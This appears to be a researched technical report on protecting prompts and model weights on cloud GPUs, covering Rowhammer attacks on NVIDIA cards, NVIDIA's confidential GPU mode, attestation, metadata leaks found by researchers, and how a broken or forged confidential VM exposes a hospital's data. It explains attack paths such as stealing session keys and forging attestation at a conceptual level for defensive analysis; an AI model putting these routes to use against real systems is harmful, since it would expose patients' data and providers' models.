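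Press accounts conflict on what GDDRHammer and GeForge can do. heise, in an article also titled *GPUBreach*, reported that GDDRHammer does not lead to a root shell and that GeForge does if the IOMMU is off. The Hacker News wrote that both attacks can read and write the host's memory, but mentioned the IOMMU condition only for GeForge. Lin, Qu and colleagues state that both escalated privileges with the IOMMU disabled, and cite both as precedents for gaining root by changing a program's credentials. Their account is more convincing because an attacker who can write to all of the host's memory can also change those credentials.

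| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Flips per GB, ECC off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | 758 | Read and write access to host memory, then root |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | 18 | Read and write access to host memory, then root |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | 45 | Root shell |
| GPUThor, undetected error | RTX A6000 | On | On | 114,488 | Root |
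| GPUThor, detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | 114,488 | Root |

GPUThor was also run against the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 with ECC off. On each of these cards and the A6000, finding a usable bit flip and escalating privileges together took 1.2 minutes or less. The same exploit took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's weaker hammering.

The results with ECC on are narrower. Lin, Qu and colleagues obtained them on a single card that they owned, after a four-day search for suitable bit flips. The version of the attack that works with the IOMMU on depends on the one undetected error they found. They estimate that the A5000 would fail more often, but their cloud provider did not let them turn on ECC to check.

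None of the four attacks has worked on a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100 and H100. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on GPUs with HBM, GPUs with GDDR6X and newer GPUs with GDDR6, and found no bit flips on any of them. This does not prove that HBM is immune, because an attack pattern has to suit the memory chip and its defences. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect.

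Some data-centre GPUs, such as NVIDIA's L4 and L40S, use GDDR6 instead of HBM. Lin, Yan and colleagues could not cause real bit flips on an L4, but when they simulated a flip, the rest of their attack on the host worked. The driver's weaknesses are therefore not specific to the A6000, and attackers could exploit them on other cards if they found another way to corrupt a GPU's page tables.

Another reason the hospital's four H100s would be a poor target is that these attacks reach the host only if the GPU driver runs in the host's kernel, as it does on a workstation or a server that shares GPUs among containers. With pass-through, the IOMMU confines the GPU to one virtual machine's memory, so an attacker who rented such a GPU and hammered its memory should gain root only in a virtual machine they already controlled.

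The GPUThor team recommends that operators who share GPUs keep different customers off the same card, restrict untrusted GPU programs and watch the ECC error counters, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). However, Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the count of repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so the counters are an imperfect warning.

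### Firmware and management controllers

An attacker who controls a server's firmware also controls the host. That control can outlast the original break-in because reinstalling the operating system does not remove altered firmware. The baseboard management controller is an especially useful target because it provides remote access to the whole machine.

In February 2025, NVIDIA released a patch for CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in the management system of its boards with eight Hopper GPUs. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10 and describes an attack through the baseboard management controller. The flaws NVIDIA fixed that day could let an attacker run malicious code and gain higher privileges.

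In January 2024, NVIDIA published a bulletin on a more serious set of eleven flaws in the firmware of its DGX H100 and A100 servers, and it rates the set as critical. A second bulletin that month covers a high-severity flaw in the management controller of its BlueField 2 and 3 network processors. The bulletins are evidence that management firmware on GPU servers has had serious flaws, but they do not report that anyone used these flaws to steal data.

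### The operator

A cloud company's administrators already have the access an intruder needs to control a host. An intruder who steals an administrator's password or takes over a management tool gets the same access, and the host may record the intruder's actions as routine maintenance.

Operators also choose the settings that several of these attacks depend on. They decide whether to offer nested virtualization, whether customers share a GPU, and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. Lin, Qu and colleagues note that the IOMMU is off by default on many Ubuntu systems. Customers may be unable to change these settings and can often only ask the provider about them.

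### Why root should not be enough against a CVM

On an ordinary host, an attacker with root can read model files, prompts and device memory with the methods already described. A CVM is designed for a host that the attacker already controls. The attacker can still run any code in the host's kernel, but should get only ciphertext from the CVM's private memory.

Encryption alone would not stop an attacker from overwriting the CVM's memory or swapping its pages. AMD's SEV-SNP therefore adds a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and which accesses are allowed, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains. The processor checks this table itself and should block a forbidden change even if the hypervisor requests it.

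If DigitalOcean's host had been running other customers' CVMs, the false table entries in the CVE-2026-99312 attack could still have pointed to those CVMs' private pages. But the researchers should have been able to read only ciphertext, and the processor should have blocked any attempt to write. To get further, they would have had to break the processor's own protection, which Mior does on AMD hosts using only software.

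## How NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps the host out

NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode is designed to protect the hospital's prompt once it leaves the CVM's private memory. The CVM's driver and the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and controls. The prompt should therefore pass through shared memory and over PCIe only as ciphertext. This protection works only if the CVM is secure, because the driver keeps its copies of the keys there.

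NVIDIA publishes the general design but few details, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, compiled a fuller account from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments. Their machine had eight H100 GPUs and two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP. Confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once on this machine, so they assigned one GPU to a CVM with 64 GB of memory. They tested two such CVMs, which ran different versions of Linux, CUDA and NVIDIA's driver.

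### Starting the GPU

The host's administrator turns on confidential mode with a command sent over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a small permanent memory chip and applies it at the next reset. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the GPU locks its memory during the reset until firmware has erased it, so an attacker cannot reset a GPU and read the last customer's data. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the hospital should discover this during attestation, before it sends any patients' notes.

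The GPU contains several small processors that start one after another. According to Gu and colleagues, who cite an NVIDIA engineer, the order is as follows:

1. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's built-in start-up code checks it as well.
2. The FSP checks and starts the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources.
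3. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that can check and decrypt incoming data.

Each processor runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware from inside the CVM, but has to place it in shared memory for the GPU to fetch. The host can read the firmware there but learns nothing about the hospital from it. If the host changes the firmware, the signature check fails.

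A signature does not show that firmware is up to date, so an attacker could install an older version that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. NVIDIA aims to stop such rollback attacks, and the hospital can detect them because attestation identifies the firmware version.

### The handshake and the session keys

The driver and the GSP then agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a random private number, computes a value from it and sends the other side that value. Each then combines its private number with the value it received, and both get the same secret. The host can record both values but cannot feasibly compute the secret without one of the private numbers. The messages follow SPDM, an industry protocol for identifying hardware devices and communicating with them securely.

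A Diffie-Hellman exchange alone does not show who is at the other end. A host that intercepted the messages could agree on one secret with the CVM and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between them. The GPU therefore also has to prove its identity.

The driver and the GPU derive all their session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them:

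| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands and replies, small memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data sent to SEC2, including commands to erase memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Large transfers, such as weights and prompts |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers. Each has four keys. Applications use one for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back, and the kernel uses the other two in the same way.

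In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns that the keys are lost if the driver shuts down, and that the GPU then refuses a new session until a reset has erased its memory. Without this reset, an attacker might be able to start a session with a different driver and read what the hospital had left on the GPU. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

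### The firewall around device memory

In confidential mode, the GPU divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. A firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most registers. This should close the 1 MB window through which Zhang and colleagues reached device memory on ordinary GPUs. Their modified driver, which copied device memory, should also fail from the host because it would lack the session keys.

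Once a GPU compute engine has used protected memory, it can no longer access anything outside the protected region, and any attempt causes a memory fault. Copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first. A faulty or malicious GPU program should therefore be unable to write a patient's notes into shared memory in plaintext.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the GPU's main register range as an attacker on the host would. The range covers 16 MB, and they read it 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all:

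| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In a scan of the GPU's registers, turning on confidential mode reduced the number of locations that returned a nonzero value from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most registers from the host. But the scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them the host could still change. Also, a location that returned zero may be unused rather than blocked.

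NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 remaining locations do. Some presumably let the host manage the GPU, since NVIDIA deliberately leaves a few registers open for that purpose. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain what each one does and why the host needs it.

The mode also restricts other ways to get information from the GPU. The baseboard management controller receives only basic information about the GPU's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and JTAG, an interface for testing chips. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that leaves them on. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

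Confidential mode does not support Multi-Instance GPU, so customers cannot use the covert channel that Zhang and colleagues found in it.

### GPU attestation

The hospital needs evidence that the CVM is connected to a genuine NVIDIA GPU with the right firmware and confidential mode on. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies. When the GPU starts, it combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. It uses the built-in key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. NVIDIA's own certificates authenticate the built-in key, and the full chain has five certificates.

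A program called a verifier checks the GPU. It can run inside the CVM or on a remote server, such as NVIDIA's attestation service. Gu and colleagues traced the version that runs inside the CVM, and Nertney describes the remote one. The main steps are similar:

1. The verifier checks the certificate chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The local verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case an attacker has tampered with the one supplied by the driver.
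2. The GPU receives a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that nobody has used before.
3. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 records. Each record holds a hash of part of the firmware or configuration.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with those that NVIDIA has published for that driver and firmware version.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and the driver starts accepting programs.

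The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old report that the GPU signed when its firmware was intact. NVIDIA's remote service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same GPU.

The verifier can check the CPU's attestation report together with the GPU's. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes giving the CVM secrets such as the model's decryption key only after both pass. The host can block the messages and prevent the model from starting, but it should not be able to forge a report without the GPU's key.

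Attestation still leaves the hospital dependent on NVIDIA, which supplies the GPU, the expected hashes and the list of revoked certificates. A matching hash shows that the firmware is a version NVIDIA released, but that version could still have undiscovered flaws. According to NVIDIA's release notes, users can also set the ready state by hand, so a careless administrator could send prompts to a GPU that nobody had verified.

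### One block of a prompt

Suppose a doctor's prompt contains 500 tokens, which take up 2,000 bytes. The encrypted connection from the hospital now ends inside the CVM, where vLLM converts the text to tokens. The block then travels as follows:

1. The driver software encrypts the block inside the CVM's private memory with AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, and one of the copy-engine keys. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on both the ciphertext and the key.
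2. The driver software places the ciphertext and the tag in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all access.
3. A copy engine fetches them over PCIe by DMA. It computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and compares the two.
4. If the tags match, the copy engine decrypts the block and places it in protected device memory. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails.

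The GPU then computes on the plaintext. The answer returns the same way, encrypted with a different key. An attacker who controls the host should be able to observe only this:

| Where the block is | What the host can read |
|---|---|
| Network connection to the CVM | Ciphertext |
| The CVM's private memory | Ciphertext |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext and tag, with their size and timing |
| PCIe link | Ciphertext and tag, with their size and timing |
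| Protected device memory | Nothing, because the firewall blocks access |
| Bounce buffer, on the way back | The answer as ciphertext and tag, with their size and timing |

The weights take the same route when the model loads, so someone who controls the host should see 140 GB of ciphertext and learn little beyond the model's size.

Programs that request pinned memory still work, although the GPU can no longer read that memory directly. According to Nertney, NVIDIA's software instead encrypts the data and moves it through bounce buffers. If a program requests direct GPU access to memory it has already allocated, the software returns an error.

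### How counters stop replayed messages

A valid tag shows that the message came from someone with the key, but not that it is new. The host could save the encrypted block from one patient's prompt and later put it in the bounce buffer in place of another patient's. Without further protection, the GPU would accept it and the doctor might get a summary of the wrong notes.

Besides the key, AES-GCM needs a 96-bit number called the initialisation vector. The driver and the GPU each keep a counter for this number and increase it after every message. If the first patient's block used number 41, both sides then move on to 42. If the host sends the old block again, the GPU tries to decrypt it with 42, computes a different tag and rejects the message. The host cannot make the GPU go back to 41, because the GPU always uses its own counter and ignores any number that comes with the message.

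The counters also reveal missing or reordered messages. If the host removes a message, the two sides' counters no longer match and the next transfer fails. The host can stop the model this way, but it learns nothing about the prompt. Because the counter changes with each message, two identical prompts produce different ciphertexts, so the host cannot tell that a doctor has sent the same text twice.

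The same key and number must never encrypt two different messages, because that would weaken AES-GCM. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys before the numbers run out, but in August 2025 NVIDIA did not support key replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in its mode for several Hopper GPUs. In that Hopper mode, the application crashes if the numbers run out, and the user has to restart the CVM to get new keys.

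At a billion messages a second, a full 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 trillion years, so NVIDIA's warning suggests that only part of the number counts messages. NVIDIA also warns in the release notes that an attacker with superuser access could collect large amounts of ciphertext produced with one key and try to break it.

### What leaked on six data paths

Besides the prompt and the weights, the traffic between a CVM and its GPU includes commands from the driver, error reports sent back to it, and signals that a task has finished. Nertney writes that confidential mode encrypts command buffers, synchronisation data and other internal driver data to prevent side-channel attacks, but Gu and colleagues found that it leaves some of this data unprotected.

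They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to encryption functions, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor. They identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU:

| Data path | What the mode protected | What the host could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies, by encryption | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
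| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data, by encryption | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Memory fault reports | Details of each fault, by encryption | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Most commands, by encryption, and set-up commands, by signatures | Set-up commands, their queue and their completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Commands, by signatures | The commands and their completion signals |
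| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

The command path had the clearest leak. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its labels in plaintext, including the command's place in the queue and the number of memory blocks it fills. For commands that fill more than one block, Gu and colleagues report that the length often reveals the command's type. The labels are easy to find because the shared memory contains a table of their addresses. The host can recognise this table when it searches memory because the first entry is the table's own address.

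The host can also change the two pointers that mark which command to read or write next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in the wrong order, but they do not report carrying out such an attack. The encryption should still prevent the host from writing its own commands.

Timing leaked the approximate size of transfers through the GSP. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one CVM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar amounts of time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An attacker who watched the command queue might be able to tell large transfers from small ones, but the researchers did not recover any data this way.

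Fault reports reveal little to an attacker because working programs rarely cause memory faults. When a fault does occur, for example because a program used an invalid address, the GPU encrypts the details, but one of the registers that remain readable shows when a new report has arrived.

Unified virtual memory gives a program one set of addresses for both main memory and device memory, and moves data between them automatically. In confidential mode, the driver first sends SEC2 signed commands that set up 16 pairs of protected channels. Later commands travel through these channels encrypted. The driver leaves the set-up commands unencrypted because they contain no secrets. The pointers to them have no protection, so an attacker could redirect SEC2 to forged commands, but SEC2 should reject these because they lack a valid signature.

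When the driver frees part of the device memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite that memory. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it sends the driver an unprotected signal when the job is finished. Gu and colleagues could not determine why NVIDIA designed it this way.

The host could forge this signal, and the driver would then treat GPU memory as erased when it was not. The harm would probably be limited because the GPU belongs to a single CVM. Any leftover data would be exposed to other programs in that CVM, but the firewall would still block the host. A reset erases the memory before the next customer gets the GPU.

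NVIDIA's earlier drivers signed erasure commands with a key that they also used for other tasks. Newer drivers have two keys just for erasure. One is an encryption key that the driver does not yet use, and Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may later use it to hide the commands.

### What the closed-source code leaves unknown

CUDA carries the data that matters most to the hospital. It moves the prompts and weights, the code that runs on the GPU, the inputs and settings for each computation, and the queues of commands that start the work. NVIDIA has not released the source code of the CUDA software that does this, so Gu and colleagues could not trace the data through it.

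Gu and colleagues could observe the CUDA software from outside. It obtained keys for SEC2 and the copy engines from the kernel driver, then called functions in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This fits NVIDIA's description of an encrypted copy through a bounce buffer, but it does not prove that CUDA encrypts everything it should. Gu and colleagues label their account of this path as speculation.

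The researchers sum up the study more confidently in their conference slides: "GPU-CC secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". GPU-CC is their name for confidential mode. The findings on context are well supported, because the researchers could see the exposed labels and signals in shared memory. Nothing in the study exposed the text of a prompt or the value of a weight, but the evidence on bulk data is less direct because prompts and weights travel along the one path the researchers could not inspect.

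Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend that the company encrypt the labels as well as the commands, and either make transfers through the GSP take constant time or add random delays to them.

### Attacks that NVIDIA leaves out of scope

NVIDIA's confidential mode does not cover denial of service, such as switching off the GPU or cutting the CVM's network connection, or what the company calls "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which would be difficult and would probably destroy the GPU.

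NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to protect against software attacks, replayed data, rollbacks to older firmware, attacks on the encryption and basic physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that devices placed on the PCIe link or the main memory bus should not be able to extract data. This policy is stricter than the one ANSSI attributes to hardware vendors in general, but NVIDIA can enforce it only in its own hardware. The CPU's manufacturer has to protect main memory.

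### Is device memory encrypted?

The H100 does not encrypt its device memory. Nertney writes that the GPU runs unencrypted code on unencrypted data, and that NVIDIA considers the memory safe from common physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the processor. An attacker cannot simply clip a recording device between the two.

Descriptions of Blackwell disagree on this point, partly because NVIDIA sells different products under that name. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes cover two of them. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the GPU's package, and the notes state that the GPU encrypts its traffic with them. The notes mention no such encryption for the B200, which has high-bandwidth memory inside the package, as the H100 does.

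Most likely, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its device memory and the B200 does not. NVIDIA's broader statements leave this unclear. For example, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 "protects" memory, which could mean a firewall, encryption or both.

Encrypting the GPU's memory would add little protection against an attacker who controls only the host's software, because the firewall should already block that attacker. Encryption matters against an attacker who can physically tap the connection between the GPU and its memory chips.

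### Links between GPUs

The hospital's model is too large for one H100, so its GPUs must also exchange data with each other. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. In 2023, Nertney described a design in which H100s would encrypt this traffic and pass it through bounce buffers in unprotected device memory.

Protected PCIe, a mode NVIDIA later released for using several Hopper GPUs together, encrypts data between the CVM and the GPUs but sends data between the GPUs in plaintext. NVIDIA explains that encrypting the traffic between GPUs would force it through the copy engines and slow down some workloads, so the company changed the security model to trust NVLink.

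Protected PCIe mode assigns all the GPUs and switches to one CVM, which should keep other customers away from the traffic. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could still intercept the traffic, but argues that this would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so recording equipment is probably hard to obtain, and the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The tap might also disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. An attacker with enough money and time might overcome these practical obstacles.

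The hospital cannot use Protected PCIe on its current server. As of August 2025, NVIDIA supported this mode only on air-cooled systems in which one CVM receives eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches. The alternative mode allows one GPU per CVM, without direct communication between GPUs. To run its 140 GB model confidentially on H100s, the hospital would have to rent all eight GPUs and accept that data travels unencrypted on the links between them.

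Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits built into NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, these circuits work at or near the link's full speed. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited each CVM to one B200, but a user in the same thread later reported a working system with eight B200s, full NVLink encryption and driver version 590. In July 2026, NVIDIA listed NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300.

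| GPUs | GPUs per CVM | Link to the host | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

According to NVIDIA, Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them. A server with B200s would be enough for the hospital to keep both PCIe and NVLink traffic encrypted without renting more GPUs than the model needs, if the cloud company offers that configuration.

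## Why the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's

NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps the hospital's data from everyone except the software inside the CVM. That software has to handle the data in plaintext and operate the GPU, so an attacker who can read or control the CVM can get the data without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that any compromise of the CVM undermines the GPU's protection.

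The argument rests on three features of the design:

1. The CVM holds prompts and weights in plaintext until the driver software encrypts them for the GPU.
2. The CVM holds the driver's copies of the session keys. Anyone with the right key can decrypt what passes through the bounce buffer.
3. The CVM can order the GPU to send data back. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver can send the GPU a command that gives the amount of data, its location in protected device memory and a destination in shared memory. The GPU encrypts the data and copies it there, and the driver decrypts it. Ordinary programs can request copies through CUDA, and NVIDIA lists the functions for this as supported in confidential mode.

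Gu and colleagues describe in detail how the CVM checks the GPU, but describe no check of the CVM by the GPU. A command with a valid authentication tag looks the same to the GPU whether it came from the hospital's software or an attacker's.

Most other designs have the same dependence. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ways to extend a TEE to an accelerator and found that 42 rely on a TEE in the CPU. But some designs in the survey work with or without a CPU TEE, including Microsoft's ITX for IPUs, a type of AI chip.

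Systems built on confidential GPUs also depend on the CPU's protection. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe a way for a company to prove facts about a language model, such as how it was trained, without revealing the model. They built it on Intel TDX and an H100, and verified the protocol's security with a program called Tamarin. The verification assumes that the CPU, Intel's TDX software and the GPU all work correctly, so it no longer applies if an attacker breaks the CPU's protection. It also leaves out side channels and devices that tap the memory bus.

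### Four kinds of access

"Breaking" a CVM can mean several things. Suppose the hospital runs its model in a CVM with eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode, with 17.5 GB of weights on each GPU. An attacker controls the host and has found a weakness in the CPU's protection. The result depends on what the weakness allows:

| What the attacker can do | Current prompt | Recorded bounce-buffer traffic | Weights in device memory | Future requests |
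|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read part of the CVM's memory | Only if it is in that part | Only with the right session key | Not directly | While a stolen key stays in use |
| Read all of it | Yes | Yes, if the keys are still in memory | Not directly, but often from another copy | While access lasts or the keys stay in use |
| Change it and take control | Yes | Yes, if the keys are still in memory | Yes | Yes |
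| Forge its attestation | No | No | No | Yes, if the hospital connects to a fake server |

These entries follow from the design. Nobody appears to have tested all of them on a real system.

### Reading part of the memory

A small leak may reveal a few lines of a patient's notes, a fragment of the weights or nothing useful. The most valuable target is a session key, which is 32 bytes long. An attacker who could read 1 kilobyte per second would need more than four years to copy 140 GB of weights but, after finding the key, could read it in a fraction of a second.

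An attacker who controls the host can record everything that passes through the bounce buffers from the moment the CVM starts, then decrypt it with the key. Recording takes little storage once the model has loaded, since 10,000 prompts a day at 2,000 bytes each add up to 20 MB. To decrypt a message, the attacker also needs its counter value, but should be able to find it by counting messages and checking each guess against the authentication tag.

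One key decrypts only part of the recording, because the keys differ by GPU, copy engine and direction. A key for data going to one GPU might reveal prompts and, if the attacker recorded the start-up, up to 17.5 GB of weights, but it would not reveal the answers coming back. The master secret would expose more, because the driver derives all of a GPU's session keys from it. It is unclear from Gu and colleagues' account whether the secret stays in memory after the driver has derived the keys.

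A stolen key could also let the attacker forge messages, because AES-GCM uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A host with the right keys might replace a prompt in the bounce buffer, or forge the driver's command to copy device memory and then decrypt the result. The host would have to match the counters and avoid disrupting the real driver's messages, and no published work reports such an attack. If the forged copy command worked, an attacker who could only read the CVM's memory could still get the weights out of the GPU.

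### How long a stolen key is useful

Suppose the CVM starts on Monday and the attacker records its traffic, then reads the keys on Thursday. Because Protected PCIe mode lacked key replacement in August 2025, those keys would decrypt all traffic from Monday until the CVM next restarts. If the hospital had restarted the CVM on Wednesday night, the keys read on Thursday would not decrypt traffic recorded before the restart. The attacker also could not compute the old keys from the recorded handshake, provided the driver had erased its private number.

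Replacing the keys regularly while the CVM runs (key rotation) could shorten this period, but its main purpose is to limit how much ciphertext an attacker can collect under one key. NVIDIA listed the feature as missing in early release notes for Hopper. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* express the threshold for rotation as a maximum "attacker advantage", a measure of how much better than chance an attacker can do. For AES-GCM, this advantage grows with the amount of data encrypted under one key, so a server that transfers little data could keep the same keys for a long time, even with rotation on.

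Rotation also helps against a stolen key only if the attacker cannot compute the new keys. NVIDIA's release notes do not explain how the software produces them. If it derives them from a master secret that stays in the CVM's memory, an attacker who has read that secret could compute each new key too.

### Reading all of the memory

An attacker who can read all of the CVM's memory can see current prompts and answers as text without needing the session keys. A single copy of the memory would contain only the conversations in progress and any earlier text the software had not yet overwritten. To read later prompts, the attacker would need to keep reading the memory or use the keys from the first copy to decrypt later traffic.

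The firewall would still block direct access to the weights in device memory, but the attacker may not need that copy. Linux may have kept the model file in the CVM's spare memory after loading it. If not, the key that decrypts the file may still be in the CVM's memory. The host already has the encrypted file on its disk, so with the key the attacker could decrypt all 140 GB on another computer.

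A hospital could erase the file key and clear the cached file as soon as the model has loaded. An attacker who gained access afterwards and could only read memory would then have to wait for the next start-up or try to forge a command to the GPU. The prompts would still be exposed, because every new one passes through the CVM in plaintext.

### Changing the memory

Changing memory at random may only crash the CVM. But an attacker who can make a precise change may be able to run their own code in the CVM's kernel, which would give them the same access to the GPU as the hospital's own software.

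Such an attacker could make the GPU send back the weights. The driver manages the GPU's address tables from inside the CVM, so the attacker should be able to use another program to reach vLLM's GPU memory. The GPU would encrypt the weights, the driver would decrypt them, and the attacker's code could copy the plaintext to shared memory, where the host could read it. NVIDIA measured encrypted transfers at roughly 4 GB per second when it introduced the mode. At that speed, copying the hospital's model would take 35 seconds. NVIDIA's operations guide now recommends a newer version of OpenSSL that encrypts faster, so the copy could take less time.

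The attacker could also copy the intermediate results that device memory holds for prompts the model is processing. They could alter a summary before the doctor receives it. They could also try other attacks on the GPU, such as injecting code into a running program. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks usually require direct access to the victim's GPU, which a breach of the CVM provides.

Key rotation would not help here, because the driver always has the current keys. The attacker could decrypt older recordings only if the keys from that time were still in memory.

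Attestation might not reveal the change either. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up. Even if the hospital repeated it every hour, the CPU's report would contain the hash of the software the CVM started with, which a later change to the running kernel would not normally alter.

### Forging the attestation

An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation reports endangers the hospital's data the next time the hospital starts a server or opens a connection. The forgery does not give the attacker access to the hospital's current CVM, whose memory stays encrypted. Recorded traffic also stays unreadable, and the firewall still protects the weights in device memory.

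The attacker can then run an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine and send the hospital a forged report that contains the expected hash. The hospital would send future requests, including patients' notes, to this machine, where the host could read them. If the hospital also released the model's decryption key again, the attacker would get the model too. The attacker does not need the real CVM's session keys for this, but data that the hospital sent only to the real CVM remains safe.

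The GPU would not necessarily prevent this. Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100 and found that the driver and the GPU agree on session keys during start-up, before the verifier requests the GPU's report. The user then switches the GPU to its ready state, and on a fake server the attacker can do this. This account conflicts with *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which states that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds and so suggests that an unverified machine could not get them. The attacker could also leave confidential mode off and show the hospital a report from a different GPU.

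Forging the CPU's report requires a secret from the processor or its attestation software. Researchers have obtained such secrets with devices attached to the memory modules, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. NVIDIA listed Milan among the CPUs that support the H100's confidential mode.

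### What the GPU's protection still achieves

As long as the CVM is intact, someone who controls the host should learn little beyond the labels, sizes and timings that leak from the data paths. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists prompts, generated tokens, weights and intermediate results among the data that the CPU and GPU protect together.

The GPU's protection also has some value after a partial breach. An attacker who can read only a small part of the CVM's memory cannot simply copy the weights through a window into device memory, as they could on an ordinary GPU. Because the GPU erases its memory between customers, an attacker who breaks a later customer's CVM should find none of the hospital's data.

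The attacks in this section bypass the GPU's own defences, which keep working. The GPU's firmware is genuine, its firewall blocks the host and its encryption remains sound. Its attestation report would be accurate and pass every check even while an attacker in the CVM copied out the weights. NVIDIA cannot fix a flaw in AMD's or Intel's memory protection with a GPU update, so the hospital has to wait for the CPU's manufacturer to release a fix and then for the cloud company to install it.

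### Whether anyone has demonstrated the whole attack

NVIDIA's design implies that if a hostile host breaks a CVM, it could then read data from a confidential GPU, but no published experiment appears to have demonstrated the full attack.

The closest demonstration is TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Poster: TEE.fail*. They used a device on an Intel system's memory bus to extract a signing key, then used the key to forge TDX attestation reports. They then attacked applications built on dstack, Phala Network's tool for running software in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a chat interface for a language model without a TEE, which still passed NVIDIA's attestation. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers calling CVMs the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

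TEE.fail confirms that forged CPU attestation can defeat the checks on a GPU service. The attacker would then receive the hospital's future prompts. But Chuang and colleagues do not report reading a confidential GPU's memory or decrypting recorded traffic between a CVM and its GPU.

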